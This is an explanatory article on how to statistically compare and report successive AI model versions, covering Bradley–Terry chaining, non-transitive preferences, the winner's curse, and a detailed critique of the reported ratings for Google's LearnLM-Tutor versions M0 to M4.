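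*The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) describes this mistake. The paper's point goes beyond the familiar one that the 0.05 threshold is arbitrary. A blog post by Gelman with nearly the same title compares estimates of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant and the second isn't, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14.1, which isn't significant.

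Even p-values that are far apart can fail to indicate a difference between two effects. According to *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If these came from two identical experiments, the difference between the estimates would be only about 1.1 times its standard error. A developer who wants to say that one update helped more than another has to test the difference directly.

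### Which versions to compare

The Bradley–Terry model turns a series of comparisons into one scale. It gives each version a strength s, and the probability that version A beats version B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

The difference in strength between two versions equals the logarithm of the odds of winning, where the odds are the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss. These differences add up along a chain of versions, so the odds multiply. A win rate of 55% means odds of 55/45, or about 1.22. After four such steps, the odds of the last version beating the first are (55/45)⁴, or about 2.23, which is a win rate of 69%.

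This makes it useful to compare a new version with an old one. Detecting a true win rate of 69% with 80% power takes about 54 independent judgments, while detecting the 55% win rate of a single step takes 785. Near an even split, four equal steps produce almost four times the margin over 50% that one step does, and the number of judgments needed is inversely proportional to the square of that margin.

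| Comparison among five versions | Question answered | Judgments for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Each version against the one before | Did this step help? | 785 per step, 3,140 in all |
| The four steps pooled | Did the average step help? | 785 in all |
| The fifth version against the first | Is the newest better than the oldest? | 54 |
| The fourth and fifth, each against the first | Did the last step help? | About 3,530 in all |

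Even the 3,140 judgments in the first row would give only a 41% chance that all four steps reach significance.

The last row shows a drawback of using a fixed reference version. Comparing every release with the same old model lets the developer reuse its stored answers and puts all the win rates on one scale, but the difference between two recent versions then combines the noise of two comparisons. The reference can also become too weak to be useful, since two versions that each beat it 97% of the time are hard to tell apart.

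Comparing the newest version with the oldest is the cheapest way to show that the model has improved, but it can't show when the improvement happened or whether the newest version is worse than the one just before it. A developer with money for about 100 judgments per release could reasonably use half to compare the new version with the previous one, to catch a serious decline, and half to compare it with one from several releases ago.

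Some teams compare every version with every other and publish a table of the results, which reintroduces the problem of multiple tests. Five versions make ten pairs, and a Bonferroni correction raises the number of judgments needed per pair to detect a 55% win rate from 785 to about 1,330. Large automatic benchmarks can also be too small to separate similar models. Kotawala found that one with 12,032 questions could not separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten with 80% power. Allowing for similarity among questions on the same subject raised this to six.

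### When the strengths don't add up

The 69% figure depends on the model's assumptions. Each version must have a single strength that is the same against every opponent, and every comparison must sample the same kinds of rater and prompt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, lists transitivity among the model's assumptions: if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C.

Groups of people can violate this even when each person is consistent. Suppose equal numbers of raters hold these preferences:

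- group 1 ranks version 3 first, then 2, then 1
- group 2 ranks version 2 first, then 1, then 3
- group 3 ranks version 1 first, then 3, then 2

Groups 1 and 2 prefer version 2 to version 1, so version 2 has a win rate of 67%. Groups 1 and 3 prefer version 3 to version 2, so version 3 also has a win rate of 67%. Multiplying the odds from the two comparisons (2 × 2) gives odds of 4 to 1, or a predicted win rate of 80% for version 3 over version 1. But only group 1 prefers version 3 to version 1, so the true win rate is 33%, and most people like version 3 less than the original even though most people preferred each update to the version before it.

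Cycles this strong are probably rare. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looked for cycles in 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of model strengths could reproduce it, whereas chance alone would produce about 2.5% (p = 0.008). This small excess may come from combining voters and prompts with different leanings, as in the example above.

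A second kind of failure matters more for successive versions. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes to test whether closely related models follow the Bradley–Terry rule. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the rule predicts (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). Between different generations from one lab, they were 1.12 times as large. Based on their scores, one version of Yi-Large should have beaten another 55% of the time, but it won 65% of their 229 direct votes.

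This is probably because near-copies share most of their quirks, so the vote depends on the few details in which they differ. When the models are unrelated, differences in taste add noise that pulls the result towards an even split. The estimate for versions comes from only 17 pairs and falls to 1.21 when ties are counted, though votes from a year later show an effect in the same direction.

Leaderboard scores will tend to understate how often a new version beats the old one, and only direct comparisons fix that. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate to within 3 points, while estimates from votes against other opponents stayed 2.5 points off however many votes there were. Chaining results across versions can instead overstate the improvement. If each step of 55% is inflated by a factor of 1.37 and the comparison of the first and last versions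 only by 1.12, four steps lead to a true end-to-end rate of about 66% instead of 69%. Detecting that difference takes about 78 judgments instead of 54, still far fewer than testing one step requires.

The choice of reference version can also affect a ranking. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had AI judges compare 20 models and found that some models' ranks depended on which model was the fixed opponent. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, preferences were inconsistent on 4% of prompts when the three models compared differed clearly in quality, and on 8% when all three were close. A weaker judge was inconsistent on more than 20% of prompts in both cases. Averaging over prompts left no outright cycles between models. Although these results come from AI judges, they are a reason to include at least one direct comparison of the first and last versions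 in a chain of human comparisons.

### Testing for a trend

A trend test checks whether results tend to rise with the version number. If all the comparisons are on one scale, the team can fit a Bradley–Terry model in which strength grows by a constant amount β per release, and test whether β is zero. A comparison between versions d releases apart then gives about d² times as much information about β as a comparison between consecutive versions, so comparing the oldest version with the newest is efficient.

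Suppose four successive versions are each compared with the same reference model in 50 new judgments and win 24, 28, 31 and 35. No version differs significantly from the one before it, but the trend test gives p = 0.02. The test uses the order of all four results, so it can detect a gradual rise that comparisons between consecutive versions miss.

A significant trend supports the claim that later versions generally did better, but it does not imply steady progress. If the four versions won 24, 24, 35 and 35, the p-value would be even lower, at about 0.005, although two of the three updates left the number of wins unchanged. The developer should therefore show the separate results beside the trend test.

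### When the raters, prompts or rubric change

Comparing results from different rounds assumes that only the model changed, but in practice raters leave, the team writes new prompts, and someone improves the scoring guide.

Average scores are especially sensitive to a change of raters. Suppose raters' personal averages for the same answers have a standard deviation of 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and each round uses five new raters. The difference between the two panels' average scores then has a standard error of 0.4 × √(2/5), or about 0.25 points, from the choice of raters alone. A rise from 3.9 to 4.1 could easily come from a more generous panel. The safest remedy is to have the new panel also score the old version's answers, unlabelled and mixed in with the new ones.

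Side-by-side judgments remove differences in how generously raters score, but raters may still prefer different things. If engineers judged the first update and customers the second, the two win rates reflect the preferences of different groups, and combining the win rates across both updates gives a result that doesn't describe either group.

Changing the prompts can also change how versions rank. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, the system ranked fifth of seven overall came first on a set of deliberately difficult sentences. Reusing a core set of prompts in every round guards against this, as long as nobody trains the model on them. If the rubric's definition of "helpful" changes, new scores are not comparable with earlier ones unless the team rescores the old answers.

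### The best of several candidates

Developers often train several candidate versions and release the one that scores best. The winner's score is too high on average, because choosing the top score favors versions that were lucky in the evaluation. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) call this the winner's curse in *Valuing Winners*.

Suppose a team tests five candidates against the old version, with 50 independent judgments each, and all five are exactly as good as the old one. The highest-scoring one will win about 58% of its judgments on average, which is the result in the running example. A single candidate has a 16% chance of winning 29 or more, but the chance that at least one of the five does is more than half. A reader who sees "29 of 50" therefore needs to know how many candidates the team tried.

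The inflation compounds over successive releases. If a developer made four releases in this way without any real progress, combining the reported 58% win rates from each step would give the newest version an apparent 78% win rate over the oldest. A fresh comparison of the two would come out near 50%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that some companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To measure how much luck can add to a score, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a gap equivalent to a 52% win rate, and four other models ranked between them. Both scores had margins of error of about 20 points, so the gap is unsurprising, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places. The effect of testing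 more versions is less clear, because the study gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and 50 points for 20 in another.

Picking the candidate with the highest win rate is still sensible. Berman and colleagues found that corrections improve the estimate of how good the chosen option is, but not the choice. They recommend cross-fitting when the options are similar. The team picks a winner using half the data, estimates its performance from the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. The corrected estimate is noisier, which makes it harder to show that the winner beats the existing version. With 50 judgments per candidate, each half is very small, so it is simpler to collect a new sample for the chosen candidate and report only that.

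### Small average gains and many items that worsened

An average gain can also hide how performance changed on individual prompts. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared two pairs of successive small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 percentage points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5.

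Many questions could not show a change because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. For the rest, Cacioli used a method from clinical psychology that compares each patient's change with the measurement error.

| Update | Average gain | Questions analysed | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 1.6 points | 952 | 34% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 2.8 points | 652 | 47% | 39% |

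The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, but they varied by subject. Llama 3.1 did worse than its predecessor in physics, and Qwen 3 did worse in law. A lawyer who upgraded to Qwen 3 because of its higher average might therefore have got a worse tool.

The percentages are uncertain because they imply that 591 Llama questions changed, while the paper elsewhere gives the number as 426. The lower count would mean that about 23% improved and 22% worsened. The threshold for a "reliable" change is also too lenient for questions of middling difficulty. A change of two correct answers in ten counts as reliable, but a model that is right half the time would differ from itself by at least that much in about half of all repeats. Another check, which shuffled the version labels, seems to test whether gains outnumbered losses, and can't show that either exceeded chance.

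However, noise can't explain most of the larger changes. Among the questions that changed, the median shift was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen. Two sets of ten answers from the same model would differ by five or more only about 4% of the time, even on the noisiest questions. Regression towards the middle still explains some of the pattern, since a question that the old version nearly always got right had little room to improve.

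Cacioli also found that asking each question once detected these changes poorly. For the Llama pair, it missed 42% of the questions classed as changed, and a quarter of the changes it showed were on questions classed as stable. A side-by-side study with one judgment per prompt has the same weakness. The new version may be consistently worse on the 21 prompts it lost among the team's 50 judgments, or the losses may reflect unlucky answers and raters' tastes. To find out, the team could generate several new answers to those 21 prompts and to a similar number of the wins, and have new raters judge them all without knowing which were which.

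## Reporting progress between versions, with a published case

Google's development of LearnLM-Tutor, an AI tutor, shows how hard it is to describe small gains accurately. Jurenka and colleagues published ratings of five successive versions and claimed progress based partly on a comparison that was not statistically significant. The claim is more reasonable than that suggests, but its wording is too strong for some of the evidence.

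### Five versions of an AI tutor

The team wanted a model that taught by asking questions and giving hints instead of just supplying answers. It made five versions, M0 to M4, by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on example conversations. The team trained M0 only on text chats between human tutors and students, which were uneven in quality and full of remarks about the session itself, such as "looks like our time is up". It trained later versions on conversations in which AI models played both tutor and student, on maths problems rewritten as dialogues, and on a few "golden conversations" that teachers helped write to demonstrate good tutoring.

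Automatic scores guided most of the development, but the team also ran a human evaluation at the end of each training phase. Learners spent 45 minutes discussing an educational video with the tutor and then answered seven questions about it. Teaching experts rated each of the tutor's messages from these sessions separately.

| Version | Base model | Main change in training data | Teaching (experts) | Accuracy (experts) | Overall (learners) |
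|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | PaLM 2 | Human tutoring only | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| M1 | PaLM 2 | Added AI role-play | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| M2 | PaLM 2 | Dropped human tutoring, added maths dialogues and a tenth of the golden conversations | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| M3 | PaLM 2 | Added the other golden conversations and safety examples | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| M4 | Gemini 1.0 | Doubled the weight of the golden conversations | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

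The published table of ratings has no intervals or sample sizes, but the order of the scores still carries some information. If the versions were equally good and their scores equally precise, the experts' teaching ratings would have a 1 in 120 chance of rising at every step, as they did. The learners' overall ratings would have about a 12% chance of coming at least as close to a steady rise as they did.

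Most of the improvement in teaching came between M1 and M2. Suppose the experts rated 20 conversations per version (they actually rated 44 for M4), and the conversations' average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between two versions would then have a standard error of about 0.09. The rise of 0.30 from M1 to M2 is more than three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rise of 0.05 from M2 to M4 is only about half a standard error.

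The learners' ratings are harder to interpret. They rose by only 0.03 overall and fell between M3 and M4. In a separate comparison with Gemini 1.0, only 27 learners rated M4. If 27 learners rated each version and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two versions' mean ratings would have a standard error of about 0.05. The small overall rise and the fall at M4 would then be weak evidence of a real change.

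### Comparing M2 with M4

The team also compared M2 and M4 directly. As in *LearnLM*, one person played the same student with each tutor in turn. Teaching experts then read both conversations and rated each one on a rubric of 27 statements, such as "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly". They used a five-point scale and could mark a statement as not applicable. For each statement, the team compared the two conversations' ratings with a paired t-test.

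M4 scored higher on all but three criteria. It did worse at breaking information into manageable chunks, at not giving away answers too quickly, and at expressing uncertainty. In the appendix, Jurenka and colleagues write that the positive effects, "albeit without achieving statistical significance, show progress over time".

In the main text, however, they report a "significant improvement" on "Questions Appropriately". The published rubric has no criterion with that name. They describe this criterion as the natural opposite of not giving away answers, so they probably mean "Guides Appropriately", the criterion that the tutor doesn't ask too many questions. Even under that reading, the main text contradicts the appendix.

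A significant result on one criterion would be weak evidence anyway. The caption for this comparison lists only a paired t-test, while the one for a similar comparison with Gemini 1.0 also lists Holm's correction for multiple tests. With 27 uncorrected tests, M4 could easily have been significantly ahead on one criterion by chance.

The sample sizes are also doubtful. According to the caption, most criteria had more than 100 observations, but three had only 38, 51 and 44. The caption for the comparison with Gemini 1.0 gives the same three numbers for the same criteria. These counts depend on how often students became frustrated, got stuck or made mistakes, so two separate sets of conversations would be unlikely to match on all three. Someone probably copied the caption, in which case the sample sizes for the comparison between M2 and M4 are unknown.

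If the comparison did include 100 independent pairs, each test would have 80% power to detect a standardized difference (d_z) of about 0.28, or about 0.40 at the strictest step of Holm's correction. M4 could therefore have been moderately better than M2 on many criteria without any test reaching significance.

### Was the claim of progress fair?

Several other results support the claim. The automatic scores rose from M0 to M4 and roughly matched the experts' ratings. The team also measured how probable each version found the messages of real human tutors, on the theory that a model that understands teaching should find good teaching less surprising. M4 did better than M2 and M3 on this measure. (The team left out M0 and M1 because it had trained them on those messages.)

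Jurenka and colleagues also disclosed results that weaken their case, including the three declines and the lack of significance. They explain one of the declines, in the score for withholding answers. People had complained that earlier versions slowed them down and frustrated them with unnecessary questions, so the team trained later versions to give answers more readily. The lower score was therefore partly intended.

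But this evidence has substantial weaknesses. The same experts rated the same conversations on every criterion, so the results for different criteria aren't independent. If the correlation between criteria were 0.5, two equally good versions would split 27 criteria at least as unevenly as 24 to 3 about 29% of the time. The automatic scores aren't independent confirmation either, because the team used them to decide how to develop the model, and a score tends to rise when developers keep the changes that raise it.

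M4 also had a new base model, which Jurenka and colleagues say was basically the only difference from M3. The accuracy rating made its largest jump at that step, from 0.85 to 0.93, so the new base model may account for much of the gain over M2. Students benefit either way, but the source of the gain matters to a researcher who wants to copy the training method.

Comparing M4 with its base model, Gemini 1.0, is a better test of the training. The team prompted Gemini to act as a tutor. M4 was significantly better on two rubric criteria, both about getting students to participate, and experts significantly preferred it on four of five overall questions. M3's lead over its own base model, PaLM 2, had been much larger, so special training helped less as base models improved.

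Overall, the experts' ratings are good evidence that M4 taught better than M0. They make an improvement from M2 to M4 plausible but don't establish one, and the learners' ratings add little. A direct comparison of M0 with M4 would have had a much better chance of reaching significance, because it would have included the large jump at M2. A fairer summary would be:

Experts' ratings of the tutor's teaching rose from 0.57 for M0 to 0.94 for M4, mostly between M1 and M2. In a direct comparison, M4 scored higher than M2 on all except three criteria, but none of the differences was statistically significant. M4 has a newer base model, which may explain part of the gain.

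### The team's later studies

The team's next evaluation, *LearnLM*, appeared in December 2024 and was far larger, with 2,360 conversations and 10,192 expert assessments. About three experts reviewed each of roughly 1,180 pairs, which makes about 3,500 reviews, so the rating of each conversation and the comparison between them were probably counted separately in the 10,192 total.

The new study compared LearnLM directly with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was built from, so the difference between them reflects the added training rather than a change of base model. Experts preferred LearnLM by 13% on average. This figure is a mean position on a seven-point preference scale, not a win rate.

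The hierarchical analysis adjusted for differences between scenarios and between participants. The team used the same weak priors for every model and published each average with a 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval.

Even this study is inconsistent about how many people took part. It lists 186 people playing students in one place and 168 in another, and gives the number of expert reviewers as both 248 and 228. These discrepancies probably don't affect the conclusions, but readers need the number of raters to judge how far a result generalizes.

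An appendix to the study contains a good example of cautious wording. Eighteen medical students tried LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro on medical topics, and LearnLM had the higher average on all four comparison questions. The team wrote that the students "did not communicate a decisive preference for either model", and then gave the direction of the averages. It also wrote that LearnLM won a "strong majority" on enjoyment after excluding ties, which made the same preference look larger.

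The team has since published at least three more evaluations. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, from May 2025, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with rival models in 1,333 match-ups. It gave the date of every model version except ChatGPT-4o, for which OpenAI provided no dated versions. These dates are useful because companies often update a model without changing its name.

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the team and the education company Eedi reported a trial with 165 students in five British schools. Some students chatted with a human tutor, and others with LearnLM while a human tutor checked its messages. Students in the LearnLM sessions were more likely to answer the first question on the next topic correctly than those with a human tutor (66.2% versus 60.7%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, and the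 team estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better.

The team called this "a clear advantage", but the result corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.13, so "probably better" would have been more accurate. The report prints the interval and the probability in the same passage, so readers can judge for themselves, which they could not do from the 2024 table of ratings for M0 to M4.

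*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the clearest result. In Sierra Leone, 24 maths classes used Gemini in half their lessons for eight weeks, while 24 others had ordinary lessons. Test scores rose 0.258 standard deviations more in the Gemini classes than in the others, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.488 (p = 0.029). This evidence supports the report's claim that Gemini "significantly improved" learning.

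The team had registered its plan for the trial with the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's public database of randomized trials. According to the report, 1,763 students enrolled, of whom 1,637 took the final test according to the registry entry. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks, according to the report. The trial therefore measured the effect of using Gemini across both versions and can't show whether the newer one taught better.

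None of these three studies compares successive versions. But *StudentBench* (2026), which measured how much students learned for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, includes Gemini 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash. In the maths section, 97, 89 and 87 students used these versions, respectively. With about 90 students per version and no adjustment for what they already knew, a study has 80% power only for differences of about 0.42 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the whole effect of using Gemini in Sierra Leone.

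The models also ran at different settings, with Gemini 3.7 Flash at medium reasoning effort and the other two at low effort, so any gain could come from the setting instead of the version. The study states these settings, explains why it left one model out of its combined rankings, and names several newer models that it did not test.

### What other evaluations leave out

Most AI research papers report less statistical information. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks in which only 16% reported any statistics. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also says that statistical methods have been adopted unevenly.

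Papers often omit basic details of their human evaluations. *ReproHum* (Arvan and Parde, 2025) summarizes two surveys of language research. Howcroft and colleagues examined 165 papers that used human ratings and found over 200 different terms for the qualities being rated. About two-thirds of the papers didn't define their terms. Belz and colleagues examined 177 papers and found that only about 13% gave enough accessible information for someone else to repeat the study with confidence.

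Arvan and Parde then repeated one such study with new raters. It compared four systems that reword questions, and raters chose which version better kept the original meaning. On a scale from −100 to 100, the best system scored 57, compared with 58 in the original study. The second-best went from −6 to 1, so it lost slightly more often than it won in the original study and won slightly more often in the repeat. The systems ranked in the same order both times, but results near an even split can easily change direction when a study is repeated.

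Developers' announcements tend to be even briefer. For example, Anthropic announced a 59% preference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 over Claude Opus 4.5 without giving the number of judgments. With 100 independent judgments, the 95% interval would run from 49% to 68%, and the result would be inconclusive because that range includes 50%. With 1,000, the interval would run from 56% to 62%.

Companies publish error bars more often for automatic benchmarks than for human evaluations, though readers may misunderstand them. Arawjo reports in the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that most of these bars show one standard error on either side of the result. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, and two of them can have no overlap even when the p-value for the difference is as high as 0.16.

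Many error bars also lack a proper label. Arawjo notes that Anthropic described some as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", so readers can't tell whether they show standard errors or confidence intervals. The only report Arawjo had seen with clearly labelled 95% intervals was from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

### What to decide first and what to report

A developer can avoid most of these problems by writing a short plan that sets the tie rule, the main criterion and the statistical test before collecting any judgments. Otherwise the developer can easily choose the ones that make the new version look best, often without noticing. Posting the plan in a public registry gives outsiders the most assurance, but a company that can't reveal an unreleased model can save a dated plan internally and publish it with the results.

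The running example shows what a complete report contains. It assumes five raters who each judged different prompts until they had made ten decisive judgments.

| Item | Running example | Decide in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and settings | New and old version, same instructions, one answer per prompt | Yes |
| Prompts | Random sample of user requests | Yes |
| Raters | Five customers, not told which version was which | Yes |
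| Stopping rule | Ten decisive judgments per rater | Yes |
| Main question | Which answer is better overall? | Yes |
| Smallest difference that matters | A 55% win rate | Yes |
| Detectable difference | A true win rate of about 70% at best, with 80% power | Yes |
| Wins, losses and ties | 29, 21 and 30 | Only how to treat ties |
| Wins for each rater | 9, 6, 5, 5 and 4 | No |
| Effect and 95% interval | 58%, from 34% to 82% | Only the method |
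| Other criteria | None | Yes |
| Other candidates tested | None | Only how to choose between them |

The interval treats each rater's win rate as one observation. The detectable win rate of 70% is a best case because it assumes the judgments are independent.

The last two rows are the easiest to omit, but readers need the results for every criterion and every candidate, including those that did badly. If the results don't all fit in the main text, a table in an appendix is enough.

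A team may also have to depart from its plan, for example if a rater drops out or a technical fault spoils some answers. This is rarely a problem if the report explains what changed, when, and whether anyone had already seen the results. Analyses the team thought of afterwards can go in a separate section labelled exploratory.

### Choosing words that fit the evidence

Writers often summarize results with a verb that makes the claim stronger than the numbers support. "Raters chose the new version 29 times" describes what happened in the study. "Users prefer the new version" is a claim about people who weren't in it, and "the new version improved" is a claim about the model itself.

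| Evidence | Suitable wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Interval includes both 50% and differences that matter | "Won more judgments, but the result is inconclusive" | "Improved", "made progress", "performed equally well" |
| Interval is above 50% but includes 55% | "Raters preferred it, though perhaps only slightly" | "Much better" |
| Interval is entirely above 55% | "Raters clearly preferred it" | "Better at everything" |
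| 90% interval is entirely between 45% and 55% | "Performed about equally overall" | "Identical" |
| Ahead on most criteria, none significant | "Scored higher on most criteria, none significantly" | "Improved on most criteria" |
| Several updates significant only when pooled | "The updates helped on average" | "Every update helped" |

The limits of 45% and 55% belong to the running example, and another team might choose different ones.

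Some common phrases are best avoided. "A trend towards significance" suggests that more data would have made the result significant, but it could equally have moved the result further from significance. "Significant" on its own is ambiguous, because many readers take it to mean "large". "No significant difference" is accurate, but people often remember it as "no difference", so the interval needs to appear beside it.

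Cautious wording can undersell real progress, since a busy reader may take "inconclusive" to mean that the new version failed. The best way to prevent this is to give the direction and the numbers before the verdict. A reader who sees "29 wins to 21" can tell that the new version was ahead.

### The running example, written badly and well

A poor report of the running example might read:

> Human evaluators preferred the new version 58% of the time, a clear improvement over its predecessor.

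The percentage is correct, but the sentence leaves out the ties, the size of the study and the fact that one rater supplied nine of the 29 wins. The opposite mistake is just as bad:

> Human evaluation found no significant difference, confirming that the new version matches the old one.

With an interval from 34% to 82%, the study couldn't confirm anything of the kind. A better report needs only a paragraph:

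> Five customers compared answers from the new and old versions without knowing which was which. They chose the new version 29 times and the old version 21 times, and judged 30 pairs equally good. Leaving out ties, the new version won 58% of judgments (95% interval 34% to 82%, allowing for differences between raters). One customer gave it nine of its 29 wins. The new version may be better, but this test was too small to tell. Even under ideal conditions, it could reliably detect only a true win rate of about 70% or more. The team tested no other candidates and asked no other questions. It is releasing the new version because it costs no more to run and passed separate safety checks.

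The last sentence keeps the reasons for the release separate from the evidence of improvement. In a release note with room for only a line or two, the team could write: "In a small blind test, five customers chose the new version 29 times and the old one 21 times, with 30 ties. The result is inconclusive."

### Plotting several versions

A progress chart has to make clear what each version was compared with. If every point shows a win rate against the previous version, a flat line at 58% would mean steady improvement, and a fall from 60% to 55% would mean that progress had slowed but not reversed. Many readers would misread both. It is usually better to chart win rates against the same old version, so that a rising line means improvement, as long as the old version isn't too weak to be a useful reference.

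Each point on the chart needs a labelled 95% interval and the number of judgments behind it. The four versions from the trend test won 24, 28, 31 and 35 of 50 judgments against the same reference model, which looks like a smooth climb from 48% to 70% when plotted without intervals. Adding the intervals, which extend about 13 percentage points either way, makes it clear that neighbouring versions can't be told apart.

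Two versions can still differ significantly when their intervals overlap. In this example, the first version's interval runs from 35% to 61% and the last version's from 56% to 81%, yet the difference between the two versions is significant (p is about 0.02). Readers who care about a particular pair need an interval for the difference, which the team can print beneath the chart. Arawjo also recommends reporting intervals for differences.

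How the chart shows an interval affects how people read it. Arawjo's post describes experiments in which people who saw bar charts with error bars treated values inside the bar as more likely than values just above it, and treated the end of the error bar as a sharp cutoff. They made better judgments with gradient plots, in which the colour fades. Arawjo suggests a solid band for the 95% interval that fades out towards the 99.9% interval. Teams without the software to draw this can reasonably use a plain dot with a labelled line.

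The vertical axis can exaggerate progress as well. The learners' overall ratings of LearnLM-Tutor ranged only from 0.79 to 0.86, but on an axis that covered just those values, M3 would appear far above M0. A chart of win rates is easier to judge if it includes a line at 50% and uses the same scale from one release to the next.

Finally, the chart should mark anything else that changed between versions. A break in the line can show where the team brought in new raters, prompts or scoring rules. A new base model needs only a label, because it is a real change in the product, but readers should know about it when they interpret a gain. On a chart of LearnLM-Tutor's five versions, that label would belong at M4. Hollow points can show candidates that the team tested but never released, so that readers can see how many versions the team tried.
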